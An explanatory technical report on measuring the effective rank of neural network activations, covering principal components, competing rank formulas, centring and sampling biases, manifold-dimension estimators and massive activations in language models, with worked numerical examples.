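# Low effective rank in a model's activations, and how to test it by probing principal components against labels

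## What does it mean for activations to have low effective rank?

A neural network processes an input in stages, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. A list of d numbers is a vector with d coordinates, so each input gives one vector at each place a researcher records. Across thousands of inputs, these vectors often differ mostly along a few directions, even when they have thousands of coordinates. Such activations have low effective rank. Researchers care about this property because a few directions are much easier to examine than several thousand. The directions with the most variation may or may not be the ones that matter, though it is easy to assume they are.

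### Where the vectors come from

Much of the recent evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector, which a stack of layers then revises. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms of the residual stream, which at each token is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers apply a nonlinear function to each token separately. Both take their input from the residual stream through a linear map and add their output back into it, so a researcher can record vectors of the same length from the attention output, the MLP output or the residual stream itself.

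Effective rank can differ between those places. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured it in several families of language models in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*. They found that it was about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A claim about the effective rank of "the model's activations" is therefore incomplete without the place where they were measured.

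A direction, meaning a weighted combination of coordinates, is a better unit for describing the residual stream than a single coordinate. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so individual coordinates have no special status. The rotation also doesn't change how variation spreads over directions.

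### From vectors to principal components

The rank of a matrix is the maximum number of its rows that are linearly independent, which is how many rows you need to build all the others by scaling and adding. A single activation vector is a matrix with one row, so its rank is 1 for any model and input, unless the vector is all zeros. Rank becomes informative only when we stack many vectors into an activation matrix A, with one row per input or token and one column per unit. Wang and colleagues, for instance, collected 10 million rows for each place they studied.

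The usual next step is to subtract each column's mean, so that A records how activations differ from the average activation. With n rows, the covariance matrix is then C = AᵀA/n. Its diagonal holds the variance of each unit, and its other entries show how far pairs of units rise and fall together. The eigenvectors of C, which are the directions that C scales without turning, are the principal components (PCs). They are useful because each component's eigenvalue equals the variance of the data along it, which *A Tutorial on Principal Component Analysis* (2014) derives. PC1 is the direction of greatest variance, PC2 is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to PC1, and so on. The list of variances, from largest to smallest, is the spectrum. Many papers instead find the components by singular value decomposition, which factors A directly. *Singular Value Decomposition*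 (2026) explains that the right singular vectors of the centred matrix are the principal components, and that squaring the singular values and dividing by n gives the variances.

A made-up activation matrix with four inputs and three units shows how exact and effective rank come apart.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Input 2 | 9.9 | 10.1 | −0.1 |
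| Input 3 | −9.9 | −10.1 | −0.1 |
| Input 4 | −10.1 | −9.9 | 0.1 |

Every column already has mean zero. The exact rank is 3, since no column is a combination of the other two. The spectrum is 200, 0.02 and 0.01. PC1, which weights units 1 and 2 equally, holds 99.985% of the variance; PC2 is the difference between units 1 and 2, and PC3 is unit 3 alone. The table is nearly one-dimensional, and effective rank is the general name for soft counts of dimensions that are close to 1 here. Exact rank is too sensitive to small changes for this purpose. Rounding the entries to whole numbers lowers it from 3 to 1, while in a real network a little noise usually raises it to the maximum the matrix's size allows. Several formulas for effective rank are in use, and they can give different values.

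There is also no agreed line between low and high effective rank. Humphries (2020), in *Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction*, discusses recordings of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, where 128 components accounted for about 86% of the variance the neurons shared. The experimenters presented this as evidence of high dimensionality, but Humphries notes that 128 is roughly 1% of the possible dimensions, which one could just as well call low.

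### The rows need stating too

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports effective ranks of 57 to 63 for a Llama model with 4,096 coordinates and 116 to 139 for a Qwen model with 2,048, and interprets the low rank as a stable geometric feature of both architectures. The paper is precise about its layers but vague about its inputs. The activations came from 200 prompts, and if each prompt supplied one row of the activation matrix, the effective rank could not have exceeded 200 for any model. The figures agree across three depths of each model, but the same prompts were used at every depth, so the agreement doesn't show what other prompts would have produced.

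Low effective rank is easy to confuse with "rank collapse", which concerns a different matrix, with one row for each token of a single text. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) found that in the transformers BERT, Albert and XLNet, this matrix quickly approaches rank 1 without skip connections, the additions that carry the residual stream forward. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) argues that residual connections generically prevent the collapse in real models. Both results are about whether the tokens within one text become alike. Those tokens could all converge on one vector, and that vector could still vary in a thousand directions from text to text.

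### Variance, labels and computation

Researchers usually want to know what the directions represent, and the standard tool for this is the linear probe. They train a separate linear classifier or regression to predict a known label or score for each input from the network's activations, leaving the network unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the classifier version to examine intermediate layers. The label can be almost anything, and *LPASS* (2025), which applies probes to language models that read code, gives the number of lines in a piece of code as an example.

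Three claims are easy to confuse but need separate evidence: that a few directions hold most of the variance, that a probe given only a few directions can predict a label, and that the model's own computation depends on only a few directions. In the small matrix above, PC1 perfectly predicts a label that separates inputs 1 and 2 from inputs 3 and 4. It can't predict a label that separates inputs 1 and 3 from inputs 2 and 4, because inputs 1 and 2 have the same value along PC1, and so do inputs 3 and 4. PC2 predicts this second label perfectly, though it holds only 0.01% of the variance. If the next layer multiplies unit 3 by 1,000 and ignores the other units, the computation depends only on PC3, which has the least variance and predicts neither label.

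Trained networks show a milder form of this. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to classify two independent features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one, and got both right on unseen inputs. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%, although the final step was a linear classification for both. Inputs formed clear clusters by the easy feature along the first several principal components, which showed little of the hard feature. The experimenters knew the network was computing the hard feature because they had set both tasks, but an analyst of an ordinary model would not know this. The network is a toy, but Lampinen and colleagues describe similar biases in transformers and convolutional networks.

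If a linear probe can recover a label from a language model's activations, the information is available there, but the model may not use it. Jazayeri and Ostojic (2021), in *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, make a similar point about neuroscience. They observe that when an experimenter's linear decoder finds a variable in a brain area, there is no prior reason to think that the brain relies on such a decoder. Whether anything downstream uses the information is a causal question, and the direct test is to change the activation while the model runs and see what happens to the output.

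### Intrinsic and induced low rank

When a careful measurement finds that a few directions dominate, the cause may be the model or the data that went into the matrix and how it was prepared. In this report, low rank is intrinsic if it belongs to a particular place in the trained model and persists when the inputs, sample size, scaling and choice of tokens change. It is induced if those choices produced it.

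Neuroscientists encountered this problem first. In many experiments with tightly controlled behaviour, the number of components needed to explain a fixed share of the variance is much smaller than the number of recorded neurons. Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, attribute much of this simplicity to the task. They define neuronal task complexity, which in essence counts how many distinct activity patterns could appear during an experiment, given the task's limited range and how smoothly activity changes across it, and prove that it is an upper bound on the dimensionality of the data. A monkey that only ever reaches in eight directions will yield low-dimensional recordings however many neurons are recorded, and data from motor and premotor cortex in such a task supported this. Humphries warns that simple tasks can therefore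 mask a high-dimensional system. Similarly, a few hundred near-identical prompts can make a language model's activations look low-dimensional even if more varied prompts would not.

Whether low rank counts as intrinsic or induced depends on what one holds fixed. Suppose a company uses a model only to sort customer complaints. If the low rank persists across new complaints, larger samples and other scalings, it is a dependable fact about the model in that use, and can be called intrinsic. If the inputs are widened to include novels and computer code, the low rank may disappear, which would make it induced. Both descriptions can be correct if each states the range of inputs it covers.

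Low rank caused by extreme activation values is hard to classify. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large activations in the middle layers (up to around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B), one or two components are enough to reach 50–90% of the variance, while models whose activations grow gradually need hundreds. The trained weights produce these extreme values, so in one sense they are a property of the model. But under the definition used here, the low rank is induced if rescaling the units or leaving out a few tokens removes it.

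Low rank that comes from the weights is intrinsic. Wang and colleagues traced the low rank of attention outputs partly to the output matrix, the learned linear map that turns the combined results of an attention layer's parallel units, called heads, into the layer's output. The variance of the output along any direction is the variance of the heads' results along a matching direction, multiplied by the squared factor by which the output matrix stretches or shrinks that direction. At the bottom of the spectrum, the decline in variance came mainly from the matrix. The finding held across layers, datasets and model families, so it is persistent in the way the definition requires. Calling the low rank intrinsic does not explain why training produces such a matrix. Wang and colleagues offer the intuition that the heads' dimensions add up to the full width only if no two heads write into overlapping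 subspaces, and that some overlap is hard to avoid.

Low rank could appear in large datasets with no special mechanism behind it. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (2017) proves that matrices from a broad class of well-behaved data models can be approximated, within a fixed error on every entry, by matrices whose rank grows only with the logarithm of their size. *When big data actually are low-rank* (2024) disputes how much the proof explains, since for some of these models its bound is looser than a purely analytical one at every size. The theorem is a reason not to read too much into low rank alone, but it probably doesn't explain what happens in any particular network.

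### Effective rank and manifold dimension

Effective rank counts the linear directions that data occupies, which can exceed the number of variables needed to describe the data. Jazayeri and Ostojic distinguish three kinds of dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded units. The embedding dimension is the number of linear directions needed to capture a given share of the structured activity, usually found by principal component analysis. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent variables needed to locate a point on the surface, or manifold, where the data lies. A ring has intrinsic dimension 1 because a single angle locates each point on it. Its embedding dimension is 2 if the ring is flat, but can be 3 or many more if it is warped. The joint activity of head-direction cells in mice, which tracks which way the animal is facing, forms a warped ring.

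Effective rank is a soft version of the embedding dimension. "Intrinsic dimension" is unrelated to intrinsic low rank as defined above, so calling it "manifold dimension" avoids confusing the two.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. For each count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream after layer 2. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six principal components captured 95% of the variance. The manifold dimension is 1, since the count alone locates a point on the curve, but the curve needs about six linear dimensions. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. This does not mean that the count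 lies along a single straight direction, because a curve that twists in some directions may advance steadily in another. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the curve twists because 150 counts on a straight line would either crowd together or require enormous activations at one end, whereas a curve can keep its points apart while the activations have similar lengths.

They also replaced the part of the activation in that six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count. This changed the model's line-breaking, which adds causal evidence to the probe result. However, the 95% is a share of the variance among 150 averages, and averaging cancels most of the other differences between tokens with the same count. The figure therefore does not imply that the residual stream at layer 2 has an effective rank of six.

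The manifold dimension of a layer's activations can be far lower than the number of principal components needed to capture nearly all of their variance. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) measured both in Llama, Mistral and Pythia models, using last-token activations from samples of 10,000 sentences. The manifold dimension, estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, was on the order of 10. Capturing 99% of the variance took on the order of 1,000 principal components. That number grew in proportion to the width of the model, while the manifold dimension stayed roughly level.

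A low manifold dimension does not imply a low effective rank. Schmutz, Haydaroğlu and colleagues give an exactly solvable example in *High-dimensional neuronal activity from low-dimensional latent dynamics*. Two hidden variables move around a circle, and each neuron switches on or off according to a weighted sum of them. In the limit of many neurons, no finite number of linear directions contains the activity, even without noise. The variances of the principal components come in equal pairs, which shrink in proportion to 1, 1/9, 1/25 and so on. The first two components still hold about 81% of the total variance, so whether the activity counts as low-dimensional depends on how much weight a measure gives to the many small components.

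## How is effective rank measured, and why do the measures disagree?

The common formulas for effective rank all start from the spectrum and differ mainly in how much weight they give to small variances. They nearly agree when the spectrum is flat and then drops to zero, but when it has one large variance and a long tail of small ones, one formula can give 2 and another 88 for the same activations.

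### Five formulas and one spectrum

Most of the formulas estimate how many orthogonal dimensions of equal variance would be equivalent to the data. Del Giudice (2020) explains this idea in a tutorial with examples from personality psychology. If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the effective rank should be 10. When the variances are unequal, the formulas can disagree because they define equivalence differently.

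In an example spectrum of 100 components, PC1 has a variance of 100 and the other 99 have a variance of 1 each. The total variance is 199, so PC1 holds just over half. In the table, λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances from largest to smallest, and σ₁, σ₂, … are the singular values of the centred activation matrix. The variances are proportional to the squared singular values, so the singular values in this example are in the proportions 10, 1, 1 and so on.

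| Measure | Formula | Computed from | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | Σλᵢ / λ₁ | squared singular values | 1.99 |
| Participation ratio | (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ² | squared singular values | 3.92 |
| Entropy of the variances | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = λᵢ / Σλⱼ | squared singular values | 19.7 |
| 90% threshold | smallest k for which λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ 0.9 Σλᵢ | squared singular values | 81 |
| Entropy rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), where qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | singular values | 88.2 |

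Stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance of the largest component, which here is 199/100, or 1.99. It doesn't depend on how the remaining 99 is divided among the other components. If a single other component held all 99, the stable rank would still be 1.99.

The participation ratio depends only weakly on the shape of the tail, because it squares the variances. PC1 contributes 10,000 to the denominator and the other 99 components contribute 99 in total, so the ratio is 39,601/10,099, or about 3.9. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the participation ratio as the exact rank with a penalty for unevenness. It equals the rank divided by 1 + s²/μ², where μ and s² are the mean and variance of the component variances. Here μ is 1.99 and s² is about 97, which gives 100/25.5, the same value of about 3.9.

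The entropy measure treats each component's share of the variance as the probability that a randomly drawn piece of variance came from that component. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely components that would leave the same uncertainty about the draw. If PC1 holds half the variance and 99 other components split the rest equally, that number is 2 × √99, or about 20.

Entropy rank applies the same formula to the singular values. Taking square roots reduces the ratio of PC1 to each tail component from 100 to 1 to 10 to 1, which lowers PC1's share of the total from 50% to 9%. The tail holds the remaining 91%, so the entropy rank is close to 100.

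The 90% threshold requires 179.1 of the 199 units of variance. PC1 supplies 100 and 80 of the small components supply the rest, so the count is 81. The count depends heavily on the threshold, since 50% needs 1 component, 95% needs 91 and 99% needs 99. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) therefore reports the counts at 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.9% alongside the participation ratio.

A related method counts the singular values above some fixed fraction of the largest. On the worked spectrum, the count is 100 for any fraction below a tenth and 1 for any fraction above it. The measured rank of real activations can be nearly as sensitive to a cutoff. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) uses a rank with a tolerance of 0.05 to study how alignment training shifts a model's activations. Raising the tolerance to 0.20 reduced the average rank over a band of layers to 1 for Llama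 and Gemma models and to about 1.2 for a Qwen model.

Apart from the threshold counts, the measures always come in the same order: stable rank ≤ participation ratio ≤ entropy of the variances ≤ entropy rank. The first three belong to one family, (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)), where a higher q gives more weight to the large shares. Stable rank is the limit as q goes to infinity, the participation ratio has q = 2, and the entropy version is the limit as q approaches 1. Setting q = 0 gives the exact rank. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) uses both the entropy of the variances and the participation ratio on text embeddings, and notes that they can diverge when the tail is heavy because the entropy is more sensitive to the tail.

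No formula is correct for every purpose, and a wide gap between two of them is informative. A participation ratio of 4 and an entropy rank of 88 together indicate a few large components and a long tail, which neither number would show alone. Converting one measure into another is also risky. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier result that if the participation ratio is k, the first k components typically explain 70–80% of the variance, but in the worked spectrum the first four explain only 52%.

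### One name for several quantities

Papers use "effective rank" for several of these measures. *Differential Functionalism* and *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* use it for the participation ratio. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026), which studies transformer layers, and *NeuroLens* (2026), which studies brain recordings, use it for the entropy of the variances.

Papers that cite the same definition of effective rank can still report different values, so a reader comparing them needs to know which matrix each one used. *The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) proposed a real-valued extension of rank because exact rank is an integer and hard to optimise. The definition uses the singular values of a matrix, but the researcher chooses the matrix. For the worked spectrum, the activation matrix gives 88, while the covariance matrix, whose singular values are the variances, gives 20. *The Geometry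 of Saturation* (Gupta, 2026) credits the covariance version to Roy and Vetterli, which is defensible because their definition can be applied to either matrix.

### Centring and rescaling

Without centring, activations with no dominant direction of variation can produce the worked spectrum. Suppose 100 units vary independently with a variance of 1 each, and their average activation lies √99 (about 9.95) from zero. The uncentred calculation measures spread around zero rather than around the average, which adds 99 to the value for the direction of the average. The result is one value of 100 and 99 values of 1. Subtracting each column's mean restores 100 equal variances, and every measure in the table except the 90% threshold returns to 100.

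The same thing happens with real data. In the text embeddings of *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the mean direction dominates the spectrum unless one removes it. The rank of 1 at the loose tolerance in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* also came from the mean direction. That direction may be of interest, since the paper set out to measure a consistent shift in activations, but it describes where the activations lie on average rather than how they vary.

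One can also subtract each input's mean over the units. Chun and colleagues show that the two ways of centring generally give different participation ratios. They recommend centring each unit over the inputs when studying how a set of inputs is represented, which is the usual reason for analysing an activation matrix.

Like a rotation, multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes none of the measures. Rescaling individual units can change all of them. Many researchers divide each unit by its standard deviation, which is the same as analysing correlations instead of covariances. The effect depends on how the components relate to the units, as two matrices with the worked spectrum show:

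- In one matrix, each component is a single unit, so one unit has a variance of 100 and the others have 1. Standardising gives every unit a variance of 1, and the participation ratio rises from 3.9 to 100.
- In the other matrix, PC1 weights all 100 units equally. Each unit already has a variance of 1.99, and any two units have a correlation of about 0.5. Standardising divides everything by the same number, and the participation ratio stays at 3.9.

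Gupta claims that an effective rank based on the covariance matrix doesn't change under any invertible linear transformation of the features. The proof assumes that such a transformation preserves the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which is true for rotations but not in general. For example, two independent units, each with a variance of 1, have an effective rank of 2, but multiplying one of them by 10 reduces it to about 1.06. Comparing effective rank before and after standardising therefore shows whether a dominant component comes from a few units with large values or from many units that vary together.

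### Too few inputs

Effective rank can't exceed the number of rows, and a small sample biases it downwards well before it reaches that limit. Chun and colleagues found that the participation ratio computed directly from a sample, which they call the naive estimate, approximately follows

1/naive ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/true,

where P is the number of inputs, Q is the number of recorded units and "true" is the value for unlimited inputs and units. They compare this with the law for electrical resistors in parallel, in which the smallest resistance has the most influence on the total. The approximation assumes that all three quantities are large and that the rows of the underlying matrix have equal lengths, as do its columns.

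Neuroscientists need the 1/Q term because they record only some of the neurons in a brain area. A researcher with a language model can record every unit in a layer, so the 1/Q term drops out and the target is the value those units would give with unlimited inputs. If that true value is 500, a sample of 200 inputs gives 1/(1/200 + 1/500), or about 143. With 500 inputs the result is 250, and with 10,000 it is about 476. To get within 5% of the true value, the number of inputs must be about 19 times that value.

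The estimated participation ratio is biased low because the calculation pairs each input with itself. Suppose that every centred activation vector has length 1. The participation ratio is then 1 divided by the average squared dot product over all pairs of vectors. For two different random inputs, the squared dot product averages 1 divided by the true participation ratio, because vectors that spread over more directions overlap less. But the average also includes each vector paired with itself, where the squared dot product is always 1, regardless of how different inputs relate to each other. With P inputs, these self-pairs are a fraction 1/P of all pairs, so they add about 1/P to the average and lower the estimate.

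Chun and colleagues propose leaving such terms out. They write the numerator and the denominator of the participation ratio as averages of products of activations, and average only over terms in which all the row indices differ and all the column indices differ. Each average is then unbiased, but a small bias remains because the ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased. Centring brings in products with up to four different inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. A version that corrects only the rows suits a layer whose units have all been recorded. The amount of computation grows with the size of the matrix at the same rate as for the naive estimate.

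In synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50, the corrected estimate stayed close to 50 across wide ranges in the number of inputs and units, even with added noise. Chun and colleagues also subsampled four sets of brain recordings from mice, macaques and humans looking at natural images. The true dimensionality of these recordings is unknown, but the corrected estimate varied least with sample size.

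For their language-model test, they used a Llama 3 base model with 4,096 units per layer and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. They recorded the last token of each sentence, computed the participation ratio for each language and averaged the results. In the last layer, correcting for the columns made almost no difference, and correcting for the rows worked as well as the full correction, as expected when every unit has been recorded and only the inputs are a sample. With a tenth of the sentences, or about 48 per language, the naive estimate was far too low at every layer. Both estimates rose towards the middle layers and then fell, but the corrected one also showed finer differences between layers.

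The correction estimates the value for unlimited inputs of the same kind, not for other kinds. It also assumes that the inputs are independent draws. Ten thousand tokens from 50 documents aren't independent, because tokens in the same document share a subject and a style. The correction leaves out each token's pairing with itself, but this doesn't remove the extra similarity between different tokens in the same document.

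*NeuroLens* takes a simpler precaution: it uses the same number of trials from every recording day, so that differences in sample size can't cause differences in effective rank. This makes comparisons fairer, but it also shrinks real differences. With 200 inputs each, true participation ratios of 100 and 1,000 are estimated at about 67 and 167, so a tenfold difference looks like a 2.5-fold difference.

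Another precaution is to increase the sample and see whether the estimate levels off. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* reports ranks for 50, 100 and 200 samples. The rank levelled off well below the maximum, at less than a quarter of the 200 samples, and the paper concludes that sample size doesn't limit it. This rules out the hard limit as the explanation but not a moderate bias, because an estimated participation ratio equal to a quarter of the number of inputs would be about 25% too low under the formula above. Bootstrap resampling, which draws rows with replacement, doesn't help. Only about 63% of the rows in each resample are distinct, so the estimates tend to fall below the one from the full sample.

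Dividing effective rank by the width of the layer can also mislead when the sample is small. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, applied Roy and Vetterli's measure to activations of Gemma and Llama models on Winogrande, a set of questions about what pronouns refer to. They found that effective rank, as a share of width, fell as the models grew. The finding may well be right, but a limited sample could produce a similar trend. Suppose the true participation ratio is always a fifth of the width. With 1,000 independent inputs, the measured ratio would be about 17% of the width for a layer of 1,000 units and only 10% for a layer of 5,000. A comparison across model sizes therefore needs enough inputs for the widest model.

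### The uneven spectrum of pure noise

Sampling distorts the whole spectrum as well as the summary numbers. Suppose d units are independent noise with variance 1, so the true spectrum is flat. A sample of n rows still gives an uneven spectrum, because some directions vary more than others by chance and principal component analysis picks those out. For large matrices, the non-zero sample variances spread from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))², according to the Marchenko–Pastur law.

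For 1,000 units, the true stable rank, participation ratio and entropy of the variances are all 1,000. The law gives these approximate sample values:

| Rows | Range of non-zero sample variances | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy of the variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 to 9 | 111 | 200 | 221 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 4 | 250 | 500 | 607 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 444 | 800 | 882 |
| 100,000 | 0.81 to 1.21 | 826 | 990 | 995 |

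With 1,000 rows, the first 100 components hold about 31% of the sample variance, although any 100 directions hold exactly 10% of the true variance. About 510 components are enough to reach 90% of the sample variance, but reaching 90% of the true variance takes 900. The directions come from sampling noise, so a second sample would produce a different PC1.

The participation ratios in the table agree with the formula of Chun and colleagues, with 1,000 as the true value and no Q term. The entropy of the variances is also biased, but less than the participation ratio in this example. Gupta derives a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of samples. For r equal variances, the shortfall is about (r² − 1)/(2K), or 5 for 1,000 units and 100,000 rows, which matches the last line of the table.

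A large first component is therefore evidence of structure only if its variance is larger than noise would produce in a sample of that size. Kritchman and Nadler (2008) use this comparison to find the number of real components in noisy data. They go through the sample variances in order of size and test at each step whether the next one is too large to be noise.

### Noise that raises the estimate

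Noise in the rows raises the measured effective rank, whereas a shortage of rows lowers it. Suppose that 10 directions in a layer of 1,000 units have a variance of 1, and that noise adds a variance of 0.01 in all 1,000 directions. The noise is weak in each direction, but it adds up to half the total variance. It raises the stable rank from 10 to about 20, the participation ratio to 39 and the entropy measure to 194. The measures that are more sensitive to the tail are also more sensitive to this kind of noise.

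A trained network usually gives the same activations each time it processes the same input, so measurement noise is less of a concern than in a brain recording, but it becomes a concern again when each row is an average. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) builds a table with one row per token, containing the token's average activation across different contexts. With few contexts, each average still contains some of the variation between contexts. Oskin points out that this raises the participation ratio, while the uneven sample spectrum lowers it. The size of the increase also differs between models. The variance between contexts varied by a factor of 700 across models with the same architecture that differed only in their starting weights and training data order.

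Oskin's remedy is to split the contexts into two halves and compute each token's average separately in each half. Subtracting each half's mean over tokens gives two vectors for token t, aₜ and bₜ. An ordinary covariance matrix multiplies aₜ by itself, so the noise is also multiplied by itself and always adds variance. The split-half version instead uses the cross-covariance M, the average of aₜbₜᵀ over tokens. The noise in the two halves is independent, so its expected contribution to M is zero. Averaging M with its transpose makes the matrix symmetric, and the participation ratio of its eigenvalues is the corrected estimate.

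The correction changed the participation ratio by less than 1 for every model. The successfully trained models had average ratios between 98 and 107 over the first five layers, out of 768 units, so noise in the averages was not a serious problem here. The split can't make up for a small number of tokens, because the same tokens appear in both halves, although Oskin presents it as a remedy for both biases. If the tokens are a sample from a larger vocabulary, the unequal-index average is still necessary. For repeated brain recordings, Chun and colleagues combine the split with the unequal-index average by taking the factors in each product from two separate trials. This doesn't remove noise that persists from one trial to the next, such as a slow drift.

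### Can estimators of manifold dimension be trusted?

Estimates of manifold dimension can also disagree. The dimension has a precise meaning for any smooth surface, but it has to be estimated from a sample, usually from the distances between neighbouring points. TwoNN, which Lee and colleagues used to get a figure of about 10 for language models, compares the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In high dimensions these distances are nearly equal. The median ratio of the second to the first is about 1.41 on a two-dimensional surface, 1.07 in 10 dimensions and 1.007 in 100. Two other estimators, MLE and Gride, use ratios of distances to more distant neighbours.

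Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that these estimators do not track the true manifold dimension of a network's layers. Their proof relies on most network layers being Lipschitz, meaning that they can stretch the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map can't expand a curve into a surface, so the manifold dimension can fall but not rise from one layer to the next. Self-attention needs separate treatment because it is Lipschitz only on bounded sets of inputs.

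Published dimension estimates rise, usually in the early layers, and Schulte and Rügamer reproduced this with 10,000 text prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They also found rising estimates within each class of image in an image classifier, so a mixture of different surfaces doesn't explain the rise. On synthetic surfaces with a known dimension, TwoNN and MLE underestimated the dimension, and the error grew rapidly as the true dimension increased. For this reason, many researchers treat the estimates as lower bounds and rely on comparisons between layers. Schulte and Rügamer argue that these comparisons are unreliable too, because a constant bias could not make a level or falling dimension appear to rise.

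For language models, they add that the possible activations form a countable set, because a finite vocabulary allows only countably many texts of finite length. By the standard definitions, a countable set has dimension zero, so an estimate of 10 can't be right in this strict sense for any layer.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for what drives the estimates. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1 and raised the estimated dimension. Layer width couldn't be the cause, because it was 4,096 throughout, and the average angle between activations hardly changed. The estimates closely followed an entropy of the spectrum, which rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones. They conclude that the estimates reflect how evenly variance spreads over linear directions, which is what effective rank measures. Their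 evidence is a similarity between curves, and they leave a formal account to future work.

The estimators can reasonably be defended, because the theorem concerns dimension at infinitely small distances, while an estimator can only work at the distances between sampled points. Consider a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 units wide. A few hundred points sampled from it look like a line, and TwoNN would give a dimension close to 1. If the next layer stretches the width by a factor of 1,000, the same points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both layers, so the theorem holds, but the rise in the estimate reflects a real change in the geometry, since variation that was negligible has become large. On this view, layer-by-layer estimates describe the activations at a particular scale, but they don't count the variables that the model represents.

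Noise also distorts estimates made at small scales. When Chun and colleagues tested TwoNN on noisy synthetic data with a known manifold dimension, its estimates were much too high because noise spreads nearby points in every direction. A version of their corrected participation ratio that uses only the points within a small radius recovered the true dimension. Since TwoNN also gives estimates that are too low when the true dimension is high, it can err in either direction. Lee and colleagues' figure of about 10 is best read as describing how 10,000 sentences are spaced in activation space, not as a count of the underlying coordinates.

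## How can one tell whether low rank comes from the model or from the measurement?

Even with enough rows and a suitable formula, a low effective rank may come from a few extreme tokens, from inputs that resemble each other, or from properties that almost any network would share. Humphries warns that innocuous-looking decisions in the analysis of neural data can make it appear either that low-dimensional summaries are a convenience for the researcher or that the brain itself computes with the low-dimensional signal. To check for such effects, one can change one decision at a time and recompute the spectrum.

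### How a displaced group of rows changes the spectrum

Extreme tokens and contrasting prompts affect the covariance matrix in the same way, because both put a group of rows at a distance from the rest. Suppose that a share p of the rows belongs to one group, and that this group's mean activation differs from the mean of the other rows by a vector d. The overall mean is then (1 − p)d away from the group's mean and pd away from the mean of the other rows. The covariance matrix averages the product of each row's deviation with itself, and these two offsets contribute

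p(1 − p)² ddᵀ + (1 − p)p² ddᵀ = p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

The full covariance matrix is C = W + p(1 − p) ddᵀ, where W is the average covariance within the two groups, weighted by their sizes. The matrix ddᵀ has rank 1, so the displacement adds variance p(1 − p)|d|² along d and none at right angles to it. If that added variance is much larger than the variance of W in any direction, PC1 points almost exactly along d. The variance along PC1 then depends on p, which the researcher often chooses, as well as on the model.

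### Massive activations

Massive activations are extremely large values in a few units, often at particular token positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured their effect in ten language models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They recorded the residual stream after a middle layer on Wikipedia text, and PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. Stable rank is 1 divided by PC1's share, so it was below 1.5 in every model.

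This PC1 mostly reflects the size of the activations. In Pythia-1.4B, a token's coordinate along PC1 correlated above 0.999 with the length of the token's activation vector. PC1 holds very little information about the text. Delisle and Tan trained probes on eight of the models to classify texts by sentiment, topic or emotion, using activations averaged over each text's first 64 tokens. Across four tasks, probes given only PC1 were right 38–40% of the time, compared with about 35% for guessing evenly among the classes. Probes given the full activations were right 79–86% of the time, and deleting PC1 changed these figures by less than 0.2 percentage points.

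To find out which tokens produce such a component, one can drop the suspects and recompute the principal components. Delisle and Tan did this for the first position of each text, with texts of up to 128 tokens:

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
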